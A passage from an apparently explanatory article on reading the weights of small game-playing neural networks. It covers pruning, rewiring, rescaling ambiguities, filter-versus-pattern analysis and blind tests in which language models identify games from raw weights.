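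Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to testing how the changing data affects a network. They trained some networks by reinforcement learning and others to imitate an already trained expert whose behaviour did not change, then removed more and more weights from both. The reinforcement learners' scores began to fall after fewer weights were removed, and the researchers concluded that a network needs more weights when it also has to explore and cope with changing data. However, the imitating networks also learned from the expert's choice on every screen instead of waiting for a reward. Vischer and colleagues left separating these causes to future work.

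### Six holes and nine holes

The clearest recent comparison of short and long training is from Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (November 2026). They trained networks to play a version of Whac-A-Mole on a 10×10 grid. Moles appear briefly in nine fixed holes, and the player must walk to a mole and hit it while avoiding bad moles, which end the game. The input has separate channels for the player, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles.

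The researchers gave the weights as text to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, and asked what the network did. One network, trained for ten million steps, used only six holes. Astra located the same six but mistook the game for a treasure hunt. In a network trained for a billion steps, all nine holes stood out in the reward channel. Astra described a three-by-three grid of holes and named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs.

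Both descriptions fit the weights. Six places with something to collect could belong to many games, but a regular grid of nine places, some of them dangerous, suggests this one. The wrong name therefore seems to have come from the network's incomplete training rather than a misreading of the layout.

It is less clear why three holes were missing. The player may not yet have learned to go to them, so a mole there made no consistent difference to its best move. Cells that never hold an object also stay blank, but that explanation is less likely if moles pop up in all nine holes whatever the player does. Saved checkpoints could settle this by showing whether the weights at a hole grow when the first mole appears there or when the player starts to score there.

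The two networks compared may not be checkpoints from the same training run. Goworek and colleagues describe the ten-million-step network as an earlier one but do not say that it later became the billion-step network, so the two may have had different random starts. For the longer training, they also show the best of three networks. Their heatmaps scale the colors separately for each channel, which makes the layout of the weights easier to see but hides overall growth.

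The growth would show in the share of the reward channel's squared weight that falls on the holes. Nine of the channel's 100 cells are holes, so this share is about 9% in an untrained network. If the weights at the other 91 cells keep their starting values, the norms at the holes must grow 3.2-fold for the share to reach one half.

### Which inputs survive pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually the smallest ones. Afterward, each input either has some connections left or has none, which is a clearer distinction than how bright it looks.

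Vischer and colleagues used a procedure from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that can learn the task just as well alone. They trained a network, removed the 20% of its weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain. Each map in a series from this procedure comes from a complete new training run, so the series doesn't show successive stages of a single run, although it looks as if it does.

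One of the games was a maze of 10 by 20 cells, with 42 coins, 12 poisons and two enemies that patrol fixed gaps in the walls. The network received 1,200 inputs from six grids, one for each type of content. Pruning removed entire inputs, and every input it removed from the enemy grid represented a cell the enemies could not reach. A new, unpruned network that received only the remaining inputs learned as quickly as one that received all 1,200.

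An enemy-free cell is always zero, so its weights never grow and are easy targets for pruning. The results from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, are more informative because pruning there also removed inputs that do change during play:

- In Space Invaders, the network kept only the inputs for enemy bullets one step away from the player.
- In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, the grid for the slowest car lost the most weights and kept only the cells needed to react in time.
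- In Breakout, the bottom row of the ball's grid disappeared. The game ends when the ball gets there, so no later move can help.

These maps are closer to a record of which inputs mattered than of where objects appeared. But a pruned input was not necessarily useless. Vischer and colleagues report that Freeway players still played well after heavy pruning, while Breakout and Space Invaders players got steadily worse as more weights were removed. The inputs for distant bullets may therefore have been useful.

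The scale of the starting weights can also determine which weights survive pruning. The widely used Kaiming scheme gives smaller starting weights to layers with more inputs, so the weights in a layer with four inputs start about 17 times as large as those in a layer with 1,200. Because Vischer and colleagues pruned all layers together, a layer that started with smaller weights lost more of them, whether or not its inputs mattered. In tasks with few inputs, shrinking the first layer's starting weights tenfold made pruning reliably remove the useless inputs.

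With this change, a player of Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, needed only the pole's angle and angular velocity, not the cart's position or velocity. Another pruned Cart-Pole player, trained with DQN, also did not use the cart's velocity and still reached the maximum score. Among the simulated robots, Walker2D needed only 11 of its 22 inputs, and Ant needed 22 of its 28.

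Vischer and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of pruning came from which connections survived or from their starting values. In fully connected networks, shuffling the starting values among the surviving connections did little harm, while shuffling the connections themselves did much more, so most of the benefit came from which connections survived. Starting values mattered more in convolutional networks.

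### Connections that move during training

Grooten and colleagues added inputs of pure random noise to simulated robot tasks. A noise input changes at every step but has nothing to do with the reward, so these tasks separate how active an input is from how useful it is. In one version, they added 153 noise inputs to the 17 that HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, normally has.

The first layer had 256 hidden units but only 20% of the possible connections, so each input began with about 51. Every 1,000 steps, the program deleted the 5% of first-layer connections with the smallest weights and added the same number at random places, each with a starting weight of zero. Grooten and colleagues found that the useful inputs gained connections on average during training, while the noise inputs lost them. A few of the 17 original inputs also ended below 51, suggesting that the robot could do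 without them.

The connection count can't reflect relevance alone, however, because the layer always has 8,704 connections and the 17 real inputs can take at most 4,352. At least half of the connections must therefore stay on noise inputs.

Rewiring improved performance too. With the TD3 algorithm, the rewired network's final HalfCheetah score was 11,086, compared with 9,453 for an ordinary, fully connected network. On Humanoid, a much larger task, the scores were 4,968 and 817. A network with equally few connections in fixed places scored between the two on Humanoid, so having fewer connections and moving them both helped.

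Grooten and colleagues then shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps, without any signal to the network. After each shuffle, the number of connections on the useful inputs fell close to its starting level, then quickly recovered. The network that chose the moves lost connections at the useful inputs' old positions and grew them at the new ones. Because rewiring deletes weak connections, it can remove traces of earlier training that an ordinary network might keep.

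The noise in these experiments averaged zero, which made it easier to filter. The researchers expect a useless input to push its weights up on some steps and down on others, so the weights stay small. With 98% noise inputs, raising the average from 0 to 1 cut the score under the SAC algorithm from 9,250 to 5,642, and raising it to 4 cut the score to 637. The ordinary network did worse at every level. Many game screens use zeros and ones, which don't average zero, so useless cells on them may be harder to filter than noise that averages zero.

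### Weights that change within one episode

So far, training has changed the weights and play has left them alone. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, built agents whose weights start at random in every episode and change at every step. The change depends on the activity at the two ends of a connection, as in Hebbian learning, a theory of how brain cells strengthen their links:

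$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\,o_i o_j + B\,o_i + C\,o_j + D).$$

Here $o_i$ is the activity of the sending unit or input, and $o_j$ is the activity of the receiving unit. Each connection has its own values of $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. An evolutionary search chose these values based on how well the agents performed. The agent receives no reward signal during an episode.

Najarro and Risi published pictures of all the weights of a four-legged robot's network at three moments of an episode. The robot has 28 inputs and 128 units in the first hidden layer, so the first-layer picture is a rectangle of 28 by 128 weights, and there is no screen to compare it to. The researchers froze the weights at different moments and found that 30 to 80 steps of change were enough for good performance. They also set a third of the weights to zero mid-episode, which appeared as a black band in the picture. Ten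 steps later, the weights had recovered.

Adapting had mixed effects on performance. In a car-racing game, agents whose later layers changed during play scored 872 on average, compared with 711 for agents with fixed weights. The adapting agents' convolutional filters stayed fixed. The adapting robot walked less far than one with fixed weights when undamaged (1,051 against 1,604 units of length), but much farther with a leg injury that neither had met in training (452 against 68).

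Policy gradient leaves an input's weights alone if the input is always zero, as in a blank cell, but the terms $C\,o_j + D$ in their formula can still change them. A large weight therefore no longer shows that anything ever happened at that input. Evolution sets the five coefficients of each connection, so a picture of those would be the better counterpart to Karpathy's images.

### Saliency maps through training

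Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did follow game players through a series of checkpoints, but with saliency maps. They trained agents for 40 million frames and compared versions ten million frames apart. For each map, they blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how far the network's outputs moved:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2,$$

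where $\pi_u$ stands for the numbers from which the network calculates its move probabilities, $I$ is the original input and $I'_{ij}$ is the input with a blur around position $(i,j)$. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward.

The agents' first layer consisted of 3×3 convolutional filters, which carry no information about screen position, so pictures of the weights could not have replaced these maps. In Breakout, the early maps had no clear focus. Later, blurring the ball or the paddle changed the move, and blurring the upper left corner, where good players dig a tunnel through the bricks, changed the estimated reward. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents were sensitive to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire upward without aiming. Later agents picked out individual targets.

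Every checkpoint was given the same frames, taken from games played by fully trained agents, so the differences between maps came from the networks alone. But an early Breakout agent may rarely have encountered a wall with a tunnel in it, so its unfocused map may partly reflect an unfamiliar screen. A series of weight images would not require choosing frames.

A large gain in skill may not be obvious even in a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent from random play until it beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, but its saliency maps shifted only slightly towards the ball.

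## Why the same picture can belong to different behaviour

Two networks with identical first-layer pictures can play differently. Networks can also make exactly the same moves despite having different pictures. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second possibility in general terms, grouping weight settings into classes in which every setting computes the same function. Renumbering the hidden units, together with their outgoing weights, only changes the order in which their images appear on the page. Other changes make the picture unrecognisable without affecting play.

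### Brightness and scale

For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If someone multiplies all the weights entering a unit by 10, its activity becomes ten times as large on every screen, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change exactly:

$$\frac{w_{2,k}}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \alpha W_{ki}\,x_i\Big) = w_{2,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i\Big).$$

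*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a line-by-line proof for a unit in any layer. If the unit has a bias, the bias must be scaled by the same factor $\alpha$, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. This factor can be different for each unit.

On the nine-cell screen, dividing unit A's weights by 10 and raising its outgoing weight from 1 to 10 turns the weight-norm map on the left into the one on the right:

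$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.02 & 0.30 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 & 0.30 \\ 0.10 & 0.30 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The player's move probabilities are the same in both cases, but the middle-left cell goes from twice as bright as the cell above it to a fifth as bright.

Even when nobody rescales the units by hand, training need not settle on sensible scales, as Wang (2026) shows in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*. Wang trained eight units to imitate a single "teacher" unit. All eight started with the same pattern of weights and the same contribution to the output. When their scales also matched, all eight learned the teacher's pattern and contributed equally to the output. In a second run, one unit started with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, while the other seven started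 with small outgoing weights and large incoming ones. That one unit learned the whole task, and the contributions of the other seven shrank to zero. Both trained networks computed the same function.

Small plain gradient steps change a unit's squared outgoing weight and squared incoming length together, so the first minus the second stays fixed. In Wang's example, this difference was 32 for the successful unit in the second network and -32 for each of the others. The formulas then give a final incoming length of about 0.18 for the successful unit and 5.7 for each of the other seven, which contribute nothing to the output. A norm map of this network would therefore show almost only those seven units.

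Wang chose those scales to produce the effect, and the proofs assume normally distributed inputs. The picture is less misleading with ordinary starting weights. In Karpathy's code, each unit's incoming weights start with a length of about 1 and its outgoing weight with a typical size of 0.07, so the squared outgoing weight minus the squared incoming length is close to -1 for all 200 units. With plain gradient descent, a unit that ends up with no influence would have an incoming length of 1, and one with an outgoing weight of 1 would have an incoming length of 1.41. Brighter units would then contribute more, though the picture would understate by how much. Karpathy used RMSProp, however, which does not guarantee this relationship.

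The remedy is to draw $w_{2,k}W_{ki}$ instead of $W_{ki}$, with one brightness scale for all the units, because the factor $\alpha$ cancels in this product. If the network has several outputs, each unit has a list of outgoing weights. The length of that list, treated as a vector, can replace $w_{2,k}$ after the average is subtracted from each weight. The subtraction is needed because such networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with softmax, and, as Han and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to all the outputs doesn't change those probabilities. A unit with outgoing weights of 5, 5 and 5 to "up", "down" and "still" therefore has no effect on the move. With weights of 5, 4 and 4, the length is 7.5 before subtracting the average and 0.8 after.

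A unit can have large weights in both directions and still do little, if the screens that activate it hardly ever occur. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, scores a unit by

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_k)\,\lVert w_{2,k} \rVert^2,$$

the variance of its activity times the squared length of its outgoing weights. When a linear layer follows the unit, this is the average squared disturbance to that layer's outputs if the unit's activity is replaced by its mean. Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, leaving the networks' functions unchanged, and let each score choose which units to keep. Variance alone chose sets that overlapped about as much as random ones (0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical and chance gives about 0.33). The combined score chose the same units every time. That makes it consistent, which is less than showing that it picks the right units. In one of Asiaee's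 pruning tests, on an image classifier, even random choices ended within 0.7 points of the original accuracy after retraining.

### Up, down or nothing

When the ball moves down the right-hand column of the nine-cell screen, unit B's outgoing weight of -1 lowers the probability of "up" to 0.35. With an outgoing weight of 0 the probability would be 0.5, and with 1 it would be 0.65. The image of B's incoming weights is the same in all three cases.

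*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that one can delete a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero without changing the function. Wang's seven idle units show that training can produce units that nearly meet this condition but still have large incoming weights. A bias can also keep a unit inactive. The largest sum that a one-cell step of the ball can produce in B is 0.6, so with a bias of -0.7 the unit would never be active during such play, but its image would look the same.

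Outgoing weights also determine what a pair of units does together. Suppose the network has another unit, B′, with the same incoming weights as B but every sign reversed, so that it responds when the ball moves up. If the outgoing weights are 1 for B and -1 for B′, the pair pushes the paddle in the opposite direction to the ball. If both are 1, the pair pushes the paddle up whether the ball moves up or down.

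In that second version, multiplying each image by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives a misleading summary of the network. B and B′ cancel in every cell, leaving a blank grey square even though the pair of units strongly affects the move. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side each texture is on. Multiplying the weights through two layers showed almost no influence from certain earlier units, although those units strongly raised or lowered the response depending on the case.

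Voss and colleagues write that looking at weights "in a vacuum isn't very interesting". They compare reading weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, whose instructions make little sense until the reader knows what each stored value represents. They treat the first layer as the easy case, but only the input end of each of its weights has a known meaning. The rest of the network determines what a first-layer unit stands for and what happens when it becomes active.

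In a network with one hidden layer, printing each unit's outgoing weight next to its image is enough to show the direction of its effect. With more layers, a unit may have no single sign to print, because it can make "up" more likely on some screens and less likely on others.

### Patterns that cancel on every screen

In a difference frame, the +1s and -1s balance as long as all the objects stay whole and on the screen. The 6,400 inputs then add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all of a unit's weights does not change its sum. With 0.2 added everywhere, unit B becomes

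$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a ball moving from the top right to the middle right, the sum is still 0.5 - (-0.1) = 0.6, and it is unchanged for every other move too. The image, which used to have three positive weights, two negative ones and four zeros, is now bright nearly everywhere. In a game seen through difference frames, whether a particular cell is white or black therefore means little. Play depends on the contrast between cells, so a striped track is safer to interpret than an evenly bright patch.

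More generally, one can add any pattern $v$ to a unit's weights if

$$\sum_i v_i\, x_i = 0$$

on every screen that can occur. Suppose that the input is the plain frame and that a mole always fills the same two cells together. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on those cells do exactly what weights of 3 and -2 do. Someone who saw the second pair might conclude that the player approaches one half of the mole and avoids the other.

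Plain gradient steps only add multiples of screens to the weights, so they don't create such patterns. Any $v$ in the random initial weights stays there as part of the leftover noise. RMSProp and Adam can add more $v$ because they rescale each cell separately.

To remove these patterns, one can record many screens and look for the shortest set of weights that gives the same sum on all of them. If the recorded screens are the rows of a table $X$, the answer is

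$$W_k' = X^{+}X\,W_k,$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the inverse matrix. On the nine-cell screen this amounts to subtracting the average weight, and both versions of B then give the same picture.

The corrected picture is valid only for the kind of play that went into $X$. If a ball appears in the centre from nowhere, the difference frame has a single +1, so the original version of B has a sum of 0 and the altered version has a sum of 0.2. A change to the game can therefore make two players behave differently even if they had always made the same moves before. Some patterns also nearly cancel, or cancel on all but a few screens, and there is no clean rule for deciding which of them to remove.

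### A filter is not the pattern it detects

A unit can also have large weights on cells where what it detects never appears. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this argument about classifiers of brain recordings. Researchers often took a large weight on a measuring channel as evidence that the channel carried the brain signal they were studying.

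Their simplest example works just as well with two pixels of a flickering screen. Pixel 1 shows an object, $s$, plus the flicker, $d$. Pixel 2 shows only the flicker. To detect the object, a linear unit should subtract one pixel from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s.$$

The ideal weights are 1 and -1. Half the weight is on a pixel where the object never appears, because the unit needs that pixel to cancel the flicker.

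Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and distinguish them from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each input. For linear models they prove that one can calculate the pattern from the filter. With a single unit the formula is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance table of the inputs, which records how each pair of them varies together. If the object has a variance of 1 and the flicker an independent variance of 9, then

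$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of $w \cdot x$ is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and it correctly places the object in pixel 1 alone.

The misleading weight can be the larger one. In their second example, two classes differ only in the first input, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for the first input alone and 0.04 for the second. Both weights are positive, so the sign of a weight doesn't show whether it cancels noise. The formula again gives a pattern that is zero for the second input.

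They also ran a simulation on an 8×8 grid, which is similar to a board-game picture. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the two upper corners. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Penalties on large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, while the recovered patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable across datasets, so repeating the training and keeping only the weights that recur would not have removed them. Forcing most of the weights to zero did not help either.

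This worry is greater for games with more shared disturbance to cancel. Suppose each of the two pixels also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The best weight on pixel 2 is then $-\sigma_d^2/(\sigma_d^2+1)$ times the weight on pixel 1, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the flicker. This factor is -0.9 for a flicker variance of 9, but only about -0.09 for a variance of 0.1. The Pong screen has a plain background that Karpathy's code sets to zero, so it has little flicker to cancel. But other moving objects can act as distractors. A unit that tracks the ball might need weights elsewhere to cancel the effect of a paddle, and those weights would look like a paddle detector.

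A first-layer unit is a linear model until ReLU acts on its sum, so the formula applies unchanged to the sum. The formula is equivalent to dividing the covariance between each cell and the unit's sum by the variance of the sum. For the Pong player, this requires only 6,400 covariances from recorded play, rather than a full covariance table with 41 million entries.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative sum, so a pattern calculated over all frames mixes screens that activate the unit with screens whose sums are negative by different amounts. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends the argument of Haufe and colleagues to networks with ReLU units, in a method called PatternNet. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) applies PatternNet to text and uses separate formulas for linear and ReLU layers. For nonlinear models more generally, Haufe and colleagues suggest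 fitting the inputs as a function of the unit's output. For a hidden unit, this means estimating how the average brightness of each cell changes with $h_k$.

The recovered pattern can also mislead. If the player's paddle always follows the ball, the pattern for a unit with weights only along the ball's path will still include the paddle, because the two move together. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated sources. The filter shows which cells would change the unit's sum if someone altered them, including pixel 2 on the flickering screen, while the pattern shows what tends to be on the screen when the sum is high. A reader who wants to know what a unit detects needs the pattern, and most captions under weight pictures make claims about what a unit detects.

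### Units with several roles, and roles with several units

So far we have described unit B by its response to a ball falling on the right, but it also responds when the ball moves right along the bottom row. There, the ball moves from a cell with weight -0.1 to one with weight 0.3, which gives B an activity of 0.4. Since B has only one outgoing weight, it pushes the paddle the same way in both situations. If the correct moves differ, other units have to compensate, and a description of B based on its brightest pair of cells will be wrong some of the time.

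Voss and colleagues call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. They mostly looked at a unit's largest weights, and say they don't know how much they missed in the many small ones. Small weights can add up to more than a large one. For example, a unit might have a weight of 0.30 on one cell and -0.04 on each of eight others. On a grey scale from -0.30 to 0.30, the eight cells have a brightness of 43%, which is hard to tell from the 50% of medium grey. Yet if an object appears on all eight at once, they contribute -0.32, which outweighs the 0.30 from a ball on the bright cell and switches the unit off.

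Conversely, many units can share one function. Replacing a unit with four copies, each with a quarter of its outgoing weight, leaves the network's play unchanged. Training produced such a case in Wang's first network, where eight units share the teacher's pattern. The table shows an example with one input cell connected by a weight of 0.3 to a unit whose outgoing weight is 1.

| | Norm map, $\sqrt{\sum_k W_{ki}^2}$ | Norm map scaled by outgoing weights, $\sqrt{\sum_k (w_{2,k}W_{ki})^2}$ | Sum of sizes, $\sum_k \lvert w_{2,k}W_{ki}\rvert$ |
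|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Incoming weights ×10, outgoing weight ÷10 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Four copies, each with a quarter of the outgoing weight | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Scaling by the outgoing weights corrects for the first change but not the second. Adding up absolute values instead of squares corrects for both. But if the network contains two identical units with outgoing weights of 1 and -1, this measure counts both in full even though their effects always cancel. Merging units whose images are positive multiples of each other before calculating any map avoids this problem.

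A pattern shared by many units can also be too faint to see in any one of them. Suppose training adds 0.005 along a track in each of 200 units, on top of starting noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125. The track would be hard to see in a single image, but averaging all 200 images keeps it at 0.005 and reduces the noise to about 0.0009. Real units have outgoing weights of both signs, so a plain average could cancel the track. It is safer to look for a few images, called components, whose combinations best reproduce all 200. Voss and colleagues use a method of this kind and report that a handful of components sometimes explains the weights of a whole group of units. They also warn that a component can mix unrelated things. ReLU acts on units, not on components, so it is harder to say when a component is active.

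### The viewer's choices

Researchers who publish weight pictures choose which units to show. If a lenient viewer sees a track in one random image out of 20, an untrained Pong network with 200 units will yield about ten such images, enough for a convincing figure. Showing every unit avoids this problem, and 200 images of 80×80 cells fit into 1,600 by 800 pixels, which most computer screens can display. If there isn't room, researchers can show a random selection, as long as they also count the images without a track. It is also fair to show the units that score highest on a measure like Asiaee's, if the researchers choose the measure before looking at the images.

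Giving each image its own brightness scale removes the arbitrary factor $\alpha$, so two copies of the same player with rescaled units would have identical images. But it also makes idle units look as bright as those that influence the player's moves. Multiplying by the outgoing weights and using a common scale removes $\alpha$ without this drawback.

Units that behave differently can look the same once the signs of their weights are dropped. Unit B has five non-zero weights, so 32 different units have the same image in absolute values. In half of them, the two cells on the right-hand side have the same sign, and a ball moving from one to the other has no effect on the unit. A norm map is therefore best shown next to the signed images.

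Software can add shapes that aren't in the weights, because programs often smooth a small image when they enlarge it. If each pixel becomes the average of a 3×3 block, neighbouring pixels share six of their nine cells, so neighbours in pure noise become correlated at 0.67. The noise then looks like soft blobs about the size of a ball. Drawing each weight as a plain square prevents this.

The most useful protection against seeing shapes in noise is a set of comparison images made in the same way. Pictures from the untrained network, like the ones Phon-Amnuaisuk published, are not enough, because training also produces a few unusually large weights, and these scattered bright cells can look like a pattern. A shuffled control, with the trained weights in random order, keeps the large weights but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling each cell's weights among the hidden units instead leaves the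 norm map unchanged but scrambles the unit images, which tests whether the images of single units contain anything that the map does not.

The viewer should not know which image is which. If ten images of trained weights and ten of shuffled weights are shown in random order, a viewer who knows only that there are ten of each has a 1 in 184,756 chance of sorting them all correctly by guessing. Passing this test would show that the weights have a visible arrangement, but not that the viewer understands what the arrangement does in the game.

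## Blind tests of what can be read from the weights

Telling trained weights from shuffled ones is easier than naming the game from the weights alone. In November 2026, several researchers gave large language models this kind of test, providing the weights as plain text.

### Four games on one grid

On 2 November, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks, each trained on a simple version of a different video game: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway. Astra had to say which game each network played.

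The prompt explained the input but did not name the game. All four networks take the same 10×10 grid, split into channels. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), the prompt labelled these channels as the agent (the thing the player controls), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt presumably named the outputs too, since Astra's later answers refer to moves such as "up". Astra could not write code or run the network on any input.

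By a strict count, Astra identified three of the four games. Goworek and colleagues mention that it labeled the Freeway network Frogger, a different game about crossing a busy road. The mistake is mild, and RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra виправила іншу нейромережу* counts all four games as identified.

Using one format for all the games was a good choice, because the size of a network can reveal a lot about its purpose. These four networks have the same inputs and layers, so Astra could only tell them apart by the values of their weights.

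Of those roughly 17,000 values, 16,000 are first-layer weights. The network has 500 inputs (five channels of 100 cells), each with 32 outgoing weights. The remaining thousand or so values include everything that connects the hidden units to the moves.

A reader can find the grid in such a list without drawing it. Suppose the list gives each hidden unit's 500 weights in turn, channel by channel starting with the agent's, and row by row within each channel. Counting from zero, the bottom row of the agent's grid takes up positions 90 to 99 of each unit's weights. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so many of these ten weights grow during training, while the 90 before them keep their small starting values because their cells are always empty. If Pong's paddle moves up and down the last column, the large weights are instead at positions 9, 19, 29 and so on up to 99. The same spacing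 recurs from unit to unit, which makes it easier to notice.

### Replication and shuffled controls

Goworek and colleagues began their three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They showed the post's four networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, three times each. Each model named the game correctly all 12 times. The researchers then shuffled the weights within each matrix, as the MIT group had done in its own control, and both models' accuracy fell to chance.

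The prompt still labels the channels of the shuffled networks. If Astra had been guessing from the labels or the overall size of the weights, shuffling would have made no difference, so its success must depend on how the weights are arranged.

Twelve correct answers about four networks are weaker evidence than correct answers about twelve networks. If a model tends to repeat its answer when shown the same weights, the second and third rounds add little to the first. Random guessing among the four games would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four networks right, so luck is still unlikely to explain the result. However, the test covers only one network for each game.

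The researchers also tested several models whose weights are public. DeepSeek's figures in the table include a second task, which was to identify the shape that a small image-generating network draws.

| Reader | Correct, trained weights | Correct, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | chance |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 11 of 12 | no figure |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
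| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 of 28 | 4 of 14 |

Qwen and DeepSeek have almost the same success rate on trained weights, 38% and 39%, but on shuffled weights Qwen drops to 15% and DeepSeek only to 29%. Qwen's gap of 23 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so Qwen almost certainly gets some information from the arrangement of the weights. DeepSeek's answers probably depended little on the weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. But its sample is small, and its gap of 11 points has a standard error of about 15, so the test could have missed an ability as large as Qwen's. Kimi-K3's result is also uncertain, since luck alone would produce a lead of four or more correct answers about one time in ten.

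The shuffled scores are also needed because models could name any game, so the test has no fixed guessing rate. A model that always gives the same answer can still be right a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's only mistake was to call the Pac-Man network Sokoban, another maze game.

Qwen's accuracy varied by game. In 33 attempts at each, it named Breakout correctly 15 times and Pac-Man 14 times, about twice as often as its next most common answer. For Freeway, it gave the right answer 12 times and its most common wrong answer 11 times. For Pong, it gave the right answer 9 times and a wrong one 10 times, so taking Qwen's most frequent answer would have failed on that game. Willison (2026) had reported on his weblog that Qwen3.8-27B could interpret one of the post's networks on his laptop. This is consistent with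 the larger test, because a model that is right 38% of the time will often succeed on a single example.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, has ten tasks in reading weights, including identifying the environment a small network was trained in. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744 and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.470. The tasks also cover language models, so these averages don't show how well each model names games. The models being tested could use numerical tools but could not run the networks they were reading. With such tools, a model can calculate a weight-norm map instead of finding the pattern in a long list of numbers.

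### What the norm maps show a person

Goworek and colleagues argue that interpreting a game-playing network mostly means reading its input layer. They drew a map of the weight norms for each input channel. In the agent's channel, the Breakout map has a band along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, and the Pong map has a column. The Pac-Man map shows the corridors of the maze. The Freeway map has a vertical band up the middle, where the chicken crosses the road, and the map for Freeway's reward channel has a row along the top, where the chicken is heading.

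The agent's channel alone is nearly enough to tell the four games apart. Someone who knows the games could match each map to its game without looking at the signs of the weights, the individual hidden units or any later layer. Much of the difficulty of reading raw weights therefore seems to come from the list format.

The evidence about how well people can read the maps is informal, though. Goworek and colleagues invite readers to interpret the maps of three new games, but report no scores for people who didn't know the answers. A maze is easy to recognise in a map labelled "Pac-Man", so someone looking at 20 unlabelled maps might do worse than the researchers expect.

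The shuffled control can't show whether Astra relied on the same information as the maps. Shuffling a whole matrix destroys the norm map along with every other pattern in the weights, so a model would fail whether it used only the map or traced the network's full calculation. Shuffling each cell's weights only among the hidden units would distinguish these cases because it preserves the norm map. If a model could still name all four games, it would need only the map to do so. Goworek and colleagues did not report this control, but they tested Astra on games where knowing the layout is not enough.

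### Three new games

The researchers trained networks on three more games, using the same grid, channels, moves and network design as the MIT group. One game was Whac-A-Mole, and the other two were their own variants of familiar types of game. Astra can't have seen these networks' weights before, because the researchers trained them for this study. For each game, they trained three networks for a billion steps and showed the best one to Astra three times with the original prompt.

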